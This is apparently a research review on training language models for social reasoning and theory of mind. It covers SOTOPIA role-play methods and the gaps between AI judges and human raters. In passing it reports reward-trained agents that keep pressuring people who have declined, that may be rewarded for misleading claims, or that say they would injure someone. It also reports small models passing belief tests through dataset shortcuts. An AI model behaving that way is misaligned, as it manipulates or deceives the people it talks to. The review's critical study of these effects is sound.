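Checking now makes up a larger share of the work humans still do. In Ye and Benton's story-writing experiment, each rubric drew on ten expert assessments, but choosing between candidate rubrics took 800 and each test for over-optimisation took 100. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* recommends that trained human experts remain the standard in fields such as medicine, law and employment, because a model's biases can pass into its labels and grow stronger in the model trained on them.

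A short list of principles gives the few people who write it a lot of influence. Bai and colleagues say they chose theirs in a fairly ad hoc way and, like Sun and colleagues, they want a wider group to write future versions. A principle also leaves more to the model than an example does. "Be honest" doesn't settle whether someone may decline a wedding invitation without telling the bride why. Unless a person writes an answer or checks the model's, the model's earlier training will determine its answer.

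## How have models been trained for social reasoning, and with what results?

Social reasoning means working out what people believe, want and feel, and using that to choose what to say or do. It is harder to train than mathematics because no program can check whether "phone her this week" was good advice about missing a friend's wedding, as one can check a sum. The right advice depends on the friend, who may hate phone calls or may have guessed already. Its effects also come later, perhaps when the two next meet, so a rater who sees only the reply has to guess what they will be.

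Researchers have mostly worked around these problems in two ways. For conversation, they have two language models act out a scene and another model score the outcome. For theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and other mental states to others, they train models on short stories with questions that have known answers. Training raises scores in both cases, but human judges see smaller improvements in the conversations than AI judges do, and what models learn from the stories carries over poorly to new kinds of story.

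### Role-play with private goals

Most of the research on conversation uses SOTOPIA, a role-play environment from 2024. Each task has a scenario and two characters, each with a profile and a private goal. Language models play the characters, taking turns to speak, gesture, act or leave. In an example from *SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), Samuel, a software developer, wants his friend Mia, a school principal, to join him on a weekend trip. Samuel doesn't know Mia's goal, and she has just told him that she has commitments she can't get out of.

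Afterwards a judge, usually a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, scores each character on seven measures. Goal completion, believability and knowledge gained run from 0 to 10, and the effect on the relationship runs from −5 to 5. Keeping secrets and following social rules run from −10 to 0, so a perfect record on either scores 0. The seventh measure is financial and material benefit. The overall score is the plain average of all seven, which is why even strong agents score only 3 or 4. Researchers mostly report goal completion, where GPT-4's scores agree best with people's. Fourteen of the 90 scenarios form a hard subset.

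### Imitating GPT-4, then practising

SOTOPIA-π was an early attempt to train a model for this kind of conversation. It has four steps:

1. GPT-4 invents new scenarios and goals from prompts such as "being mad at my friend".
2. Two copies of GPT-4 act out each scenario with ten different pairs of characters, and GPT-4 scores how far each character reached its goal.
3. SFT trains Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, to reproduce what the higher-scoring characters said and did.
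4. The trained model plays both characters in further conversations. GPT-4 scores these too, and SFT trains the model on the best fifth.

GPT-4, rather than people, supplied both the demonstrations and the judgements. Across all 90 scenarios, GPT-4 gave the trained model 7.62 for goal completion, up from 5.07 before training and equal to GPT-4's own score. Imitation alone raised the score to 7.27, and practice alone raised it to only 5.83.

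Wang and colleagues also asked people to score 28 conversations per agent from the hard scenarios. The table compares the human goal scores with GPT-4's for the same scenarios.

| Agent | GPT-4's score | Human score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.21 | 4.08 | 0.13 |
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| Practice only | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 |
| Imitation only | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 |
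| Imitation, then practice | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 |

GPT-4 rated the fully trained model almost as highly as itself, but human raters scored it nearly a point below GPT-4 and only slightly above GPT-3.5. Training raised the model's score by 2.46 points according to GPT-4 and by 1.40 according to the human raters.

Most of the overrating appeared at the imitation step, which trained the model on conversations that GPT-4 had both written and scored highly. GPT-4's preference for its own style can't fully explain this, because GPT-4 overrated its own conversations by much less. The small model may have learned GPT-4's style without all of its skill, as earlier models did when they imitated ChatGPT.

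The human scores are imprecise because they cover only 28 conversations per agent. The improvement in goal completion over the untrained model fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059), though people did see clear improvements in believability, following social rules and the relationship between the characters. The benefit of the practice step is also uncertain. On a larger set of 140 hard conversations, which only GPT-4 scored, practice raised the imitating model's score only from 5.25 to 5.34.

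### Finding the turn that mattered

SOTOPIA-π trains on every turn of a successful conversation, including small talk and mistakes that didn't affect the outcome. Later methods are designed to identify the turns that contributed to success.

In *SDPO*, Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025) applied preference optimisation to segments of a conversation. They first used SFT to train a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on dialogues generated by GPT-4-turbo. The model then held new conversations. Whenever it scored below 7 for achieving its goal, GPT-4o identified an important turn that could have gone better. The model replayed the conversation five times from that point, and the best replay became the preferred version if it scored higher than the original. GPT-4o then selected the segment of the replay responsible for the higher score, usually three turns, and the algorithm paired it with a segment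 of the same length from the original.

The loss extends DPO by adding up the log-ratios over the turns in each segment:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{t=e}^{e+k}\big[\log \rho(y^w_t) - \log \rho(y^l_t)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

Here $e$ is the turn where the two versions diverge, and $\rho$ is again the trained model's probability for a reply divided by the reference model's. With one turn per segment, this is ordinary DPO. The two segments must be the same length for a constant in the derivation to cancel. When the rejected segment was two turns longer than the preferred one, training collapsed and the model could no longer hold a normal conversation.

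The table shows the goal scores GPT-4o assigned on the full set of scenarios, both when the model talked with a copy of itself and when it talked with GPT-4o.

| Training | With itself | With GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.24 | 7.70 |
| Imitating GPT-4-turbo | 7.81 | 7.53 |
| Then SFT on the better replays | 7.76 | 7.65 |
| Then DPO on single turns | 7.95 | 7.80 |
| Then a form of DPO on whole conversations | 8.29 | 8.02 |
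| Then SDPO | 8.56 | 8.13 |

Imitation lowered the model's score against GPT-4o, which Ma and colleagues attribute to the model becoming easier to persuade. SFT on the better replays hardly helped, but SDPO clearly improved the model with about 1,000 pairs built from the same replays. The benefit came from contrasting the replays with the weaker originals, as it did when Llama 2 70B judged its own answers. Training also worked best on replays the model wrote itself, giving a goal score of 8.42, compared with 8.11 for GPT-4-turbo's replays, even though GPT-4-turbo's replays scored higher.

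Three of the researchers checked 40 pairs and on average judged GPT-4o's choice of turn correct in 27, wrong in 2 and ambiguous in 11. In the ambiguous cases, they usually found the choice reasonable but couldn't tell whether it was the best one.

### Scoring each utterance with hindsight

Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *SOTOPIA-RL*, give every utterance its own reward. GPT-4o reads a finished conversation and rates how much each utterance contributed to the outcome. The reward is

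$$r_t = G \cdot A_t$$

where $G$ is the character's final goal score and $A_t$, between 0 and 1, is the contribution of utterance $t$. If Samuel ends with a goal score of 8 and his offer to share the costs gets a contribution of 0.5, that offer earns 4. GPT-4o does the same for the relationship and for knowledge gained, and the algorithm rescales and averages the three rewards. A reward model then learns to predict the result from the conversation up to that point. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters first imitates GPT-4o's conversations and then trains by reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores.

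Training improved on imitation alone only when GPT-4o could see the whole conversation while rating each utterance. The trained model then scored 7.81 on the hard scenarios, compared with 6.76 from imitation alone. When GPT-4o couldn't see what came after each utterance, the trained model scored 6.69. Much of what makes a remark good or bad apparently becomes clear only later in the conversation, which is a problem for any preference dataset that asks raters to compare single replies.

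Yu and colleagues also collected human scores. Each agent in the table talked with a model trained only by imitation.

| Agent | GPT-4o's goal score | Human goal score |
|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Reinforcement learning on the goal alone | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| Sotopia-RL (goal, relationship and knowledge) | 7.81 | 5.89 |

Human raters also found an improvement over SOTOPIA-π, but their gain of 0.48 was about half the 0.97 from GPT-4o. Going from one reward to three raised the score from GPT-4o by 0.60 and the human score by 0.09.

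Yu and colleagues conclude that the model was not exploiting its judge, because the improvement also held with five different partners and five different AI judges. But AI judges may share the same tastes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. People also saw an improvement, which partly supports the conclusion. However, the gap between GPT-4o's scores and people's grew from 1.43 points for SOTOPIA-π to 1.92 for Sotopia-RL, while the correlation between them rose from 0.67 to 0.87. GPT-4o therefore seems to have been good at telling better conversations from worse ones, but to have scored them too high.

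### Sharing credit by simulation

An utterance can also be valuable for what it makes possible, even if the conversation then goes badly for other reasons. *SAVOIR* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) estimates this value by simulation. Some of the agent's utterances are removed from a conversation, along with the partner's replies to them, and models continue the remaining conversation twice. An AI judge scores how the continuations end. The algorithm repeats this for many combinations of utterances, then uses Shapley values to divide the credit among the utterances, as Ghorbani and Zou did for training examples.

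In one example from the SAVOIR paper, the second of three utterances adds 1.2 points on its own but only 0.6 after the other two, and it averages 0.9 over all possible orders. The method samples up to 200 combinations per conversation, so valuing the utterances in one real conversation can take 400 simulated continuations.

GPT-4o again provided the demonstrations, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on them before reinforcement learning. On hard scenarios with GPT-4o as the partner, the trained model reached a goal score of 7.18. Feng and colleagues report this as a 7.5% improvement over Sotopia-RL, which scored 6.68 when they reran it with its official code. Yu and colleagues had reported 7.17 for Sotopia-RL in the same setting, which would make the improvement negligible. The rerun is a fairer comparison because it used the same computing limits for both methods, but the large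 difference between the two Sotopia-RL scores makes the size of the gain uncertain.

Five expert raters compared SAVOIR with Sotopia-RL on the 14 hard scenarios. They rated SAVOIR's replies 4.06 out of 5 for being strategic and Sotopia-RL's 3.41. They also found SAVOIR's division of credit fairer in 67% of comparisons and Sotopia-RL's fairer in 16%. However, a strategic reply doesn't necessarily achieve the character's goal.

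The trained model did less well against stronger partners. Its goal score was 6.64 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 11% lower with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and about 18% lower with Gemini 3 Pro. A more capable partner may be harder to win over in scenarios where the goals conflict. A SOTOPIA score depends on both the agent and its partner, so a model that does well against a copy of itself may do less well with a person.

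### Choosing how long to think

The agents in these methods mostly reply without reasoning first. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents*, trained models to choose among four ways of replying. The simplest is to answer at once, and the most elaborate is to propose several strategies, predict how each would turn out and combine the results. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, generated demonstrations of all four.

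Qwen2.5-72B also judged the replies during reinforcement learning. It scored how close the character was to its goal before and after each reply, and the reward depended on how much of the possible improvement the reply achieved. If $s$ is the score before the reply and $g$ the change, the scaled change is

$$\hat g=\begin{cases} g/(10-s) & \text{if } g\ge 0\\ g/s & \text{if } g<0\end{cases}$$

A reply that raises the score from 6 to 8 achieves half of the possible improvement, while one that raises it from 2 to 4 achieves a quarter. The reward also penalised long replies. Without that penalty, the average output grew from 647 to 1,617 tokens per turn and goal scores fell.

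| Goal score on hard scenarios, talking with itself | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.21 | 5.11 |
| After imitation | 7.14 | 7.21 |
| After reinforcement learning | 7.85 | 8.06 |

Imitation provided more than half of the total gain for both models, and both ended above GPT-4o's own score of 6.97. GPT-4o assigned these scores and was not the judge used in training. When Wang and colleagues tried other judges, the same trained Qwen model scored 7.31 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 8.58 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 7.85 with GPT-4o. All three judges scored it higher than a version trained with ordinary GRPO, by 0.14 to 0.41 points. Three human annotators who compared pairs of conversations also preferred it. The ranking is therefore fairly secure, but scores from different judges can't be compared.

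The best evidence that the training taught something useful comes from a buying and selling game against GPT-4o. The models had not trained on this game, and its outcome is measured by profit rather than a judge's opinion. The Qwen model won 38% of games before training and 55% afterwards, and the Llama model went from 9% to 50%. The results include no model trained only by imitation, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the demonstrations and how much from the AI scores.

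Thinking about the other person's intentions and likely reactions seems to help a model in conversation, even if reasoning habits learned from mathematics and code do not. OpenAI's o1 and several other models trained to reason at length do badly on SOTOPIA, with o1 scoring 5.69 on the hard scenarios, and Feng and colleagues suggest that deliberation may get in the way of social skill. But when Wang and colleagues restricted the Qwen model to a single way of replying, it scored 7.08 with immediate answers and 7.62 with the most elaborate reasoning.

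### What a goal score rewards

A character's goal score measures whether it gets what it wants, not whether it behaves well. In the trip example, Mia has already said she can't come, but the reply that Wang, Yu and colleagues show as a training target begins "I totally understand! But let me tell you why joining this trip" and goes on to promise that she won't regret it. A model trained on many such examples may learn to keep pressing people who have said no. If Samuel asked an assistant for advice, a better answer might be that he should accept her refusal and suggest another weekend.

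Yu and colleagues point out that a misleading claim can help a negotiator get a better deal, so rewarding results alone could encourage dishonesty. Rewarding the relationship as well gives some protection. Ma and colleagues found that relationship scores rose along with goal scores, and they take this as a sign that their model was not succeeding through threats or deception. In one example from Feng and colleagues, their reward model gives a high score to a reply in which a furniture seller admits that a handle has come off a dresser and adds that the handle is included. However, if a lie damages a relationship only after the conversation ends, an AI judge will miss it.

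Wang, Yu and colleagues tested one scenario in which a character wants to injure somebody, with nine runs per model. The model trained by imitation said in every run that it would go ahead, as the untrained model had, and it used about twice as many toxic words. After further practice, it said it would go ahead in 44% of runs, the same as GPT-4, and used far fewer toxic words. This is encouraging but comes from a single scenario.

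### Stories about false beliefs

Tests of theory of mind don't need a judge. In the classic version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The test asks where Sally will look for the marble. The correct answer is the basket, because she falsely believes it is still there. Harder versions nest one belief inside another, up to fourth-order questions such as "Where does Oliver think Chloe thinks Lily thinks Avery thinks the tangerine is?" Scripts can generate thousands of these stories with an answer key, so a program can reward correct answers, as in mathematics.

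In the first version of a 2025 paper, Lu, Zhang and colleagues claimed that reinforcement learning unlocks theory of mind in small models. They gave the later version a more sceptical title, *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* They trained Qwen models on 3,200 questions with either reinforcement learning or SFT. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for the right answer and for setting out its reasoning in the required format. SFT trained it to produce only the right answer, usually a word or phrase, with no reasoning. The table gives accuracy on fourth-order questions, which were not in the training data for either method.

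| Model | Before training | Reinforcement learning | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 23.8% | 85.8% | 88.2% |
| 3 billion | 27.5% | 88.2% | 92.7% |
| 7 billion | 28.8% | 82.8% | 94.0% |

GPT-4o scored 46.2%. A model with half a billion parameters is unlikely to have become much better than GPT-4o at understanding minds, and Lu and colleagues found signs that it had not. During reinforcement learning, models with 3 billion parameters or fewer wrote less and less as their accuracy rose. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers became 88% shorter, and it often repeated the final answer instead of giving its reasoning.

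The larger models kept their reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter version designed for long texts tracked who had seen what, and when the researchers gave its reasoning to GPT-4o-mini, that model's accuracy on the same questions rose from 30.5% to 91.8%. Accuracy was still 77.3% when they removed the concluding sentence, which often contained the answer. Reinforcement learning can therefore teach a model to track beliefs explicitly, but models trained with SFT on answers alone scored about as well without doing so. Lu and colleagues conclude that models may be able to pass these tests by learning patterns in how the stories are built.

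SFT reduced the models' scores on school maths problems almost to zero, while reinforcement learning left them unchanged. Training on one-word answers may have taught the models to skip the working that maths problems need, so demonstrations that included reasoning might have prevented the drop.

### Whether the skill carries over

Sarangi and Salam (2025) tested the claim about small models more directly in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*. They used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on every combination of three sets of questions. Hi-ToM uses scripted stories about moved objects, FANToM uses conversations that characters join and leave, and ExploreToM uses stories designed to be difficult for models. They kept a fourth set, OpenToM, for testing only.

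The models improved greatly on the kinds of question they were trained on. For example, training on FANToM raised accuracy on it from 27% to 91.5%. But on OpenToM, the seven trained models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, compared with 59.2% for the untrained model when told to reason step by step. The skill also failed to carry over to a new question format. When models trained on yes-or-no questions about FANToM conversations had to list every character who knew a fact, the best scored 45.9%, compared with 43% without training. Training on one question set sometimes reduced accuracy on another, and a model trained on ExploreToM fell to 14.5% on FANToM.

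The model trained on Hi-ToM also became more accurate as the order of the questions rose. It scored 73% on first-order questions, 78% on second-order, 87% on third-order and 94% on fourth-order, even though it had never trained on fourth-order questions. Someone working through nested beliefs would find each level harder than the last. Sarangi and Salam conclude that the model had learned statistical regularities of the dataset. This also weakens the case that Lu and colleagues' result on fourth-order questions shows generalisation, because those questions came from the same generator.

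The two studies don't flatly contradict each other. Lu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model improved from 55% to 74% on ToMi, a set of questions it hadn't trained on, so some skill carried over. But ToMi's stories are also generated by scripts and also about people moving objects between containers. The skill seems to transfer to similar puzzles, but not to ones with different stories or a different form of answer. Both studies used small models, so neither shows what the same training would do for a much larger one.

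*Social-R1* (2026) addresses both weaknesses with a hard test written by experts and rewards for the reasoning process. Questions that experts write individually should contain fewer patterns that a model can exploit than questions from a script. A reward for reasoning would also penalise the empty explanations that Lu and colleagues saw in their smallest models. But it brings back the problem of judging, because an answer key can be used to check where Sally will look but not whether an explanation of her behaviour is good.

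### Human examples, AI scores and answer keys

These studies use different training signals, which the table separates into examples written by people, scores from an AI judge, and answer keys that a program can check.

| Study | Human examples | AI scores used in training | Answer keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, SOTOPIA-π | None; GPT-4 demonstrated | GPT-4, for each character in a conversation | None |
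| Ma and colleagues, SDPO | None; GPT-4-turbo demonstrated | GPT-4o, for conversations and segments | None |
| Yu and colleagues, Sotopia-RL | None; GPT-4o demonstrated | GPT-4o, for each utterance | None |
| Wang and colleagues, adaptive social learning | None; Qwen2.5-72B demonstrated | Qwen2.5-72B, for each reply | None |
| Feng and colleagues, SAVOIR | None; GPT-4o demonstrated | An AI judge, for simulated continuations | None |
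| Lu and colleagues | None | None | Used for both SFT and reinforcement learning |
| Sarangi and Salam | None | None | Used for reinforcement learning |

Wang, Yu and colleagues used GPT-4 to produce the demonstrations because good human conversations are hard to collect in quantity, though they suggest forums, films and existing dialogue collections as possible sources. Human judgements were easier to obtain. The team paid American raters $1.50 for a task of up to ten minutes. This is more than twice the $0.67 that the budget studies assumed for a preference label, but still modest for an opinion on a whole conversation.

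## Which comparisons in social reasoning have not been made?

None of the conversation studies trained a model on human-written demonstrations, so they can't show whether such demonstrations teach social reasoning better than preferences do. The nearest evidence comes from related problems, such as predicting survey answers and choosing polite words.

### Predicting how people will answer

Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, collected 2.9 million answers from about 400,000 Americans in 210 experiments. They trained models to predict each answer from the person's background, the text they had read and the question. They trained one version with SFT on the answers alone, another with SFT on the answers plus explanations written by GPT-4o-mini, and a third with DPO. The table gives results for Qwen2.5 14B on 40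 experiments the model had not been trained on.

| Training | Accuracy on individual answers | Distance from the real spread of answers (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9% | 0.205 |
| SFT | 69.5% | 0.151 |
| SFT with explanations | 67.6% | 0.164 |
| DPO | 74.0% | 0.181 |

SFT was best at matching groups and DPO at matching individuals, and these goals can conflict. Suppose people answer 3, 4 and 5 equally often on a seven-point scale. On this study's accuracy measure, a model that always predicts 4 scores 89%, while one that reproduces the real spread scores 85%.

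The rejected answer in each of this experiment's DPO pairs was a real answer to the same question from someone with a different background, so the training used nobody's preferences between answers. The experiment therefore compares two ways of using demonstrations, and the better one depends on the measure. The questions also had fixed options, and predicting that a friend will be hurt is only part of deciding what to say to her.

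### Honesty and kindness in polite speech

In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tracked how preference training changes the balance between honesty and kindness. In one of their scenarios, someone asks how their cake tasted, and the speaker privately gives it between one and five stars. The language model picks one of eight replies. A formula from cognitive science treats the value of each reply as a weighted sum:

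$$U = \omega_{\text{inf}}U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}}U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pre}}U_{\text{pre}}$$

$U_{\text{inf}}$ is high when the baker can work out the true rating from the reply, and $U_{\text{soc}}$ is high when the reply leads the baker to infer a good rating. $U_{\text{pre}}$ measures how well the reply conveys the mix of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to project. People trying to be both honest and kind tend to reply indirectly, such as by calling a one-star cake "not amazing". The researchers estimated the three weights from the language models' choices at intervals during training.

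The study compared eight trained versions, one for each combination of starting model (Qwen or Llama), feedback dataset (UltraFeedback or Anthropic's human preference data) and training method (DPO or PPO). The starting model seemed to matter most. Qwen gave more weight to information than Llama did with either dataset and either method, and training did not make the two converge. The dataset had a smaller effect, with the AI-generated UltraFeedback moving both models further towards information than Anthropic's data did. DPO and PPO mostly gave similar results.

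Murthy and colleagues suggest that the choice of base model and its pretraining data may have an outsized effect. But both starting models had already been through their developers' instruction training, so pretraining may not be the cause. The design may also have understated the effects of feedback data and training method, because preference training lasted only one pass and PPO's reward model had learned from parts of both feedback datasets. Every version began with SFT on the preferred answers, so the study does not compare demonstrations with preferences.

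### Positions on contested questions

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) come closer to making that comparison in *Value Drifts*. They tracked Llama and Qwen models through SFT and then preference training by asking them 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

SFT changed the models' positions quickly. On immigration, training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on real users' conversations with GPT-3.5 raised the probability of a neutral answer by 38 points, mostly in the first tenth of training. SFT on Alpaca's AI-written examples instead raised support by 15 points. Preference training on two popular datasets usually changed positions less, and Bhatia and colleagues conclude that it rarely realigns the values set by SFT. This conclusion may be too strong, since SimPO raised support on climate change by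 27 points.

The researchers blame the preference data, because the chosen and rejected answers in most pairs took similar positions and differed mainly in style. To test this, they had a Qwen model write opposing answers to 9,453 prompts. When the supportive answers were preferred, DPO raised support on immigration by 53 points and SimPO by 15, while PPO had almost no effect. When the opposing answers were preferred, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition.

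However, the study did not compare demonstrations and preferences of equal cost, and it measured which side a model takes, not how well the model deals with a person.

### Safety training and theory of mind

Another possibility is that training for one purpose damages social reasoning as a side effect. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) looked for such damage in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*. They suppressed the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing harmful requests in three small Llama and Gemma models. The models then attributed much more of a mind to chatbots, including themselves, but their scores on three theory-of-mind tests did not change significantly. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) also reports no significant change on two such tests.

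This is reassuring but does not rule out a modest effect. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on one test fell by 4.2 points, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.063). Suppressing refusals also differs from retraining a model without safety data, and neither study separated the effects of demonstrations from those of preferences.

### Demonstrations against preferences at equal cost

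We found no study that compared human demonstrations with human preferences on one social task at equal cost. The closest is Shaikh and colleagues' test, which compared four demonstrations with 500 preference labels for one person's email style. *Distilling Empathy from Large Language Models* (2025) compares SFT alone with SFT followed by DPO for empathetic replies, but GPT-4o improved the human replies used in training, and AI judges scored the results.

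*What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison of demonstrations with rewards. In one scenario, Maya asks her colleague Leo for help with a presentation. Leo should give the presentation if Maya can't attend, but only review her slides if she can. Only Maya knows whether she can attend, so if Leo replies "Don't worry, I'll take over", he sounds kind but may be wrong. After the conversation, both characters record the plan they agreed on. A program checks whether the plan works, and an AI judge checks whether the conversation supports it.

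| Training of Qwen3 8B | Passed both checks | AI judge's goal score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.4% | 7.47 |
| SFT on 209 teacher dialogues | 25.8% | 7.35 |
| Reinforcement learning on outcomes | 28.3% | 7.83 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 31.7% | 7.29 |

The combination worked best, as the two-stage view predicts, though it had the lowest goal score. Reinforcement learning's lead over SFT amounts to only six of the 240 test conversations. The rewards came from the program and an AI judge, so the result provides little evidence about human preferences.

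### Human against AI feedback, and no human examples at all

We found no study that trained a model for a social task on human feedback and on AI feedback, then had people score both versions. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* made this comparison for general helpfulness and harmlessness. Banerjee and colleagues compared human and AI preference data at equal cost, but they tested helpfulness and summaries and used an AI judge. They found that splitting $13,000 between the two sources generally gave worse results than spending it all on the better one.

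*Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does include human scoring of a social task. Fifteen annotators with backgrounds in psychology chose among replies from three models trained for emotional support, without knowing which model wrote each reply. But each model was trained with a different method, so the choices can't isolate the effect of the feedback's source.

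Several studies have come close to self-alignment for social tasks. *From Generic Empathy to Personalized Emotional Support* (2025) trains models with SFT on support conversations, then on preference pairs the models generate themselves, and people evaluate the results. *RLVER* (2025) uses emotion scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. We found no study that excluded human social examples from every stage, including the starting model's instruction training.

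### New situations and further training

The nearest study for new cultures is *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Commonsense Reasoning in LLMs*, by Almheiri, Hossam and colleagues (2025). They trained models on 12 examples from one Arab country and tested them on customs across 13 Arab countries. DITTO, Shaikh and colleagues' method, raised Gemma 2's accuracy on multiple-choice questions by an average of 23 points from 34.6%. In pilot tests, DITTO beat SFT and ordinary DPO on these questions.

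However, each question had three options, so Gemma's initial score was close to chance. When the researchers measured whether the model gave the correct ending the highest probability, DITTO added less than one point. Examples from Indonesia and the United States could help with the multiple-choice questions as much as Arab examples. Much of the gain may therefore have come from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions rather than learning about Arab customs.

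Transfer to other social situations has been uneven:

- In *NormGym* (2026), fine-tuning raised joint success on unfamiliar norms of a familiar type from 0% to at most 13.7%. The models still barely changed their beliefs about a norm after seeing how others behaved.
- *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) reports that skills carried over well between some negotiation and scheduling tasks but not others.
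- In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026), models trained only on first-order questions about beliefs scored 74% on second-order questions after reinforcement learning and 65% after SFT. Answer keys supplied the rewards.

We found no study that compared human demonstrations with human preferences on transfer to new relationships or to long conversations. Kang and colleagues, for instance, capped conversations at 20 turns.

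We also found no study that made this comparison after further training. The closest work is on compassion for animals, where Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that ordinary instruction training removed most of the difference between two methods. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) found that the kind of later training also matters. A model that had learned such compassion scored 30.3% on 30 test items after reinforcement learning on coding, compared with 15.4% after reinforcement learning on helpfulness.

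*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) simulated simple learners that first acquired good conduct and then trained on rewards for completing tasks. The reward training raised their probability of breaking the rules from below 0.1% to at least 99.9%. Mixing the earlier data into the reward training kept that probability at or below 0.01%. It is unknown whether the same remedy would preserve a language model's social skills.

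### Why results from summaries and mathematics may not carry over

Social advice has no answer key, and even two well-informed judges may disagree about it for good reasons.

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) studied such disagreement in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. Three psychiatrists used the same instructions to rate 360 AI replies to messages about mental health. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Interviews showed that each had a coherent approach. One put safety first, another prioritised keeping the person engaged, and the third paid more attention to culture.

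Averaging hides this kind of disagreement. Suppose one psychiatrist gives a reply 5 out of 5 because it sends the user straight to a crisis line, and another gives it 1 because it ends the conversation. The average is 3, the same as for a bland reply that both consider mediocre. A reward model trained on averages can't distinguish the two replies, and more ratings of the same kind would only make the average more precise.

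An AI judge gives more consistent scores, but it may miss the same problems as the model it trains. In *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?* (2026), two AI judges and four people ranked six models as emotional companions. The reported agreement figures imply an average correlation of about 0.94 between the AI judges' rankings and 0.44 between two people's. The correlation between the AI and average human rankings was 0.55. These numbers are rough because there were only six models, but they show that agreement between AI judges is weak evidence that people would agree too. AI judges can also give failures high scores. In Kang and colleagues' tests, an AI judge scored conversations out of 10 for achieving the goal. Of those that scored at least 8, 36% failed at least one of two checks, on whether the plan worked and whether the conversation supported it.

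Good evidence also supports AI judges. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found them much more reliable than crowd workers, and generally reliable where experts agreed. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), human and AI rankings of 150 conversations correlated at 0.85. But when two conversations were one point apart on the AI scale, people chose the higher-scoring one only 51% of the time. Preference training often compares two answers from the same model, whose scores may well be that close. An AI judge could therefore rank finished models well and still provide poor training labels.

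### An experiment that could settle the question

A suitable task would be advice on difficult personal conversations, such as declining a friend's wedding invitation. Researchers would first give a pretrained model general instruction training with no social examples. They would then train separate copies at budgets of $2,000, $10,000 and $40,000, with three runs for each. The table shows the middle budget, using the earlier invented prices of $20 per demonstration, $4 per label and $60 per hour. The real experiment would use actual costs, including recruitment and checking.

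| Version | Human work | What $10,000 buys |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Writing answers for SFT | 500 answers |
| Demonstrations as pairs | The same answers, used with DITTO | The same 500 answers |
| Preferences | Comparing the model's answers | 2,500 labels |
| Both | Writing answers, then comparing the model's | 125 answers and 1,875 labels |
| AI feedback | Writing answers; an AI does the comparing | 125 answers and 1,875 AI labels, with money left over |
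| Self-alignment | Writing and testing principles | 167 hours |

The same pool of skilled people would do all the human work, each randomly assigned to write answers or compare them. Those comparing would label fresh answers in several rounds, since a fixed set of pairs would put preference optimisation at a disadvantage. A second AI-feedback version would spend the leftover money on more AI labels. Testing the untrained starting model with the written principles in its prompt would show whether any of this training was necessary.

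New raters would choose between conversations from two versions without knowing which version produced each, much as 15 annotators compared supportive replies in *HEART* (2026). The researchers would report how raters from different backgrounds chose, as well as the average. In part of the test, people would bring a real problem with a friend or relative, judge the advice themselves, and report two weeks later how the conversation with that person had gone. *AttuneBench* (2026) also uses participants' own annotations as its standard. AI judges would score everything too, but only to measure where their judgements differ from people's.

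The test would have five parts:

1. New examples of familiar situations.
2. Relationships missing from the training data, such as landlords and former partners.
3. Situations from other cultures, with raters from those cultures.
4. Conversations of 40 turns or more, after training on at most six.
5. All of the above again, after further training on ordinary instructions and on coding.

Such a comparison should also check for sycophancy and factual errors. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning for empathy made a model more empathetic but did not correct its sycophancy.

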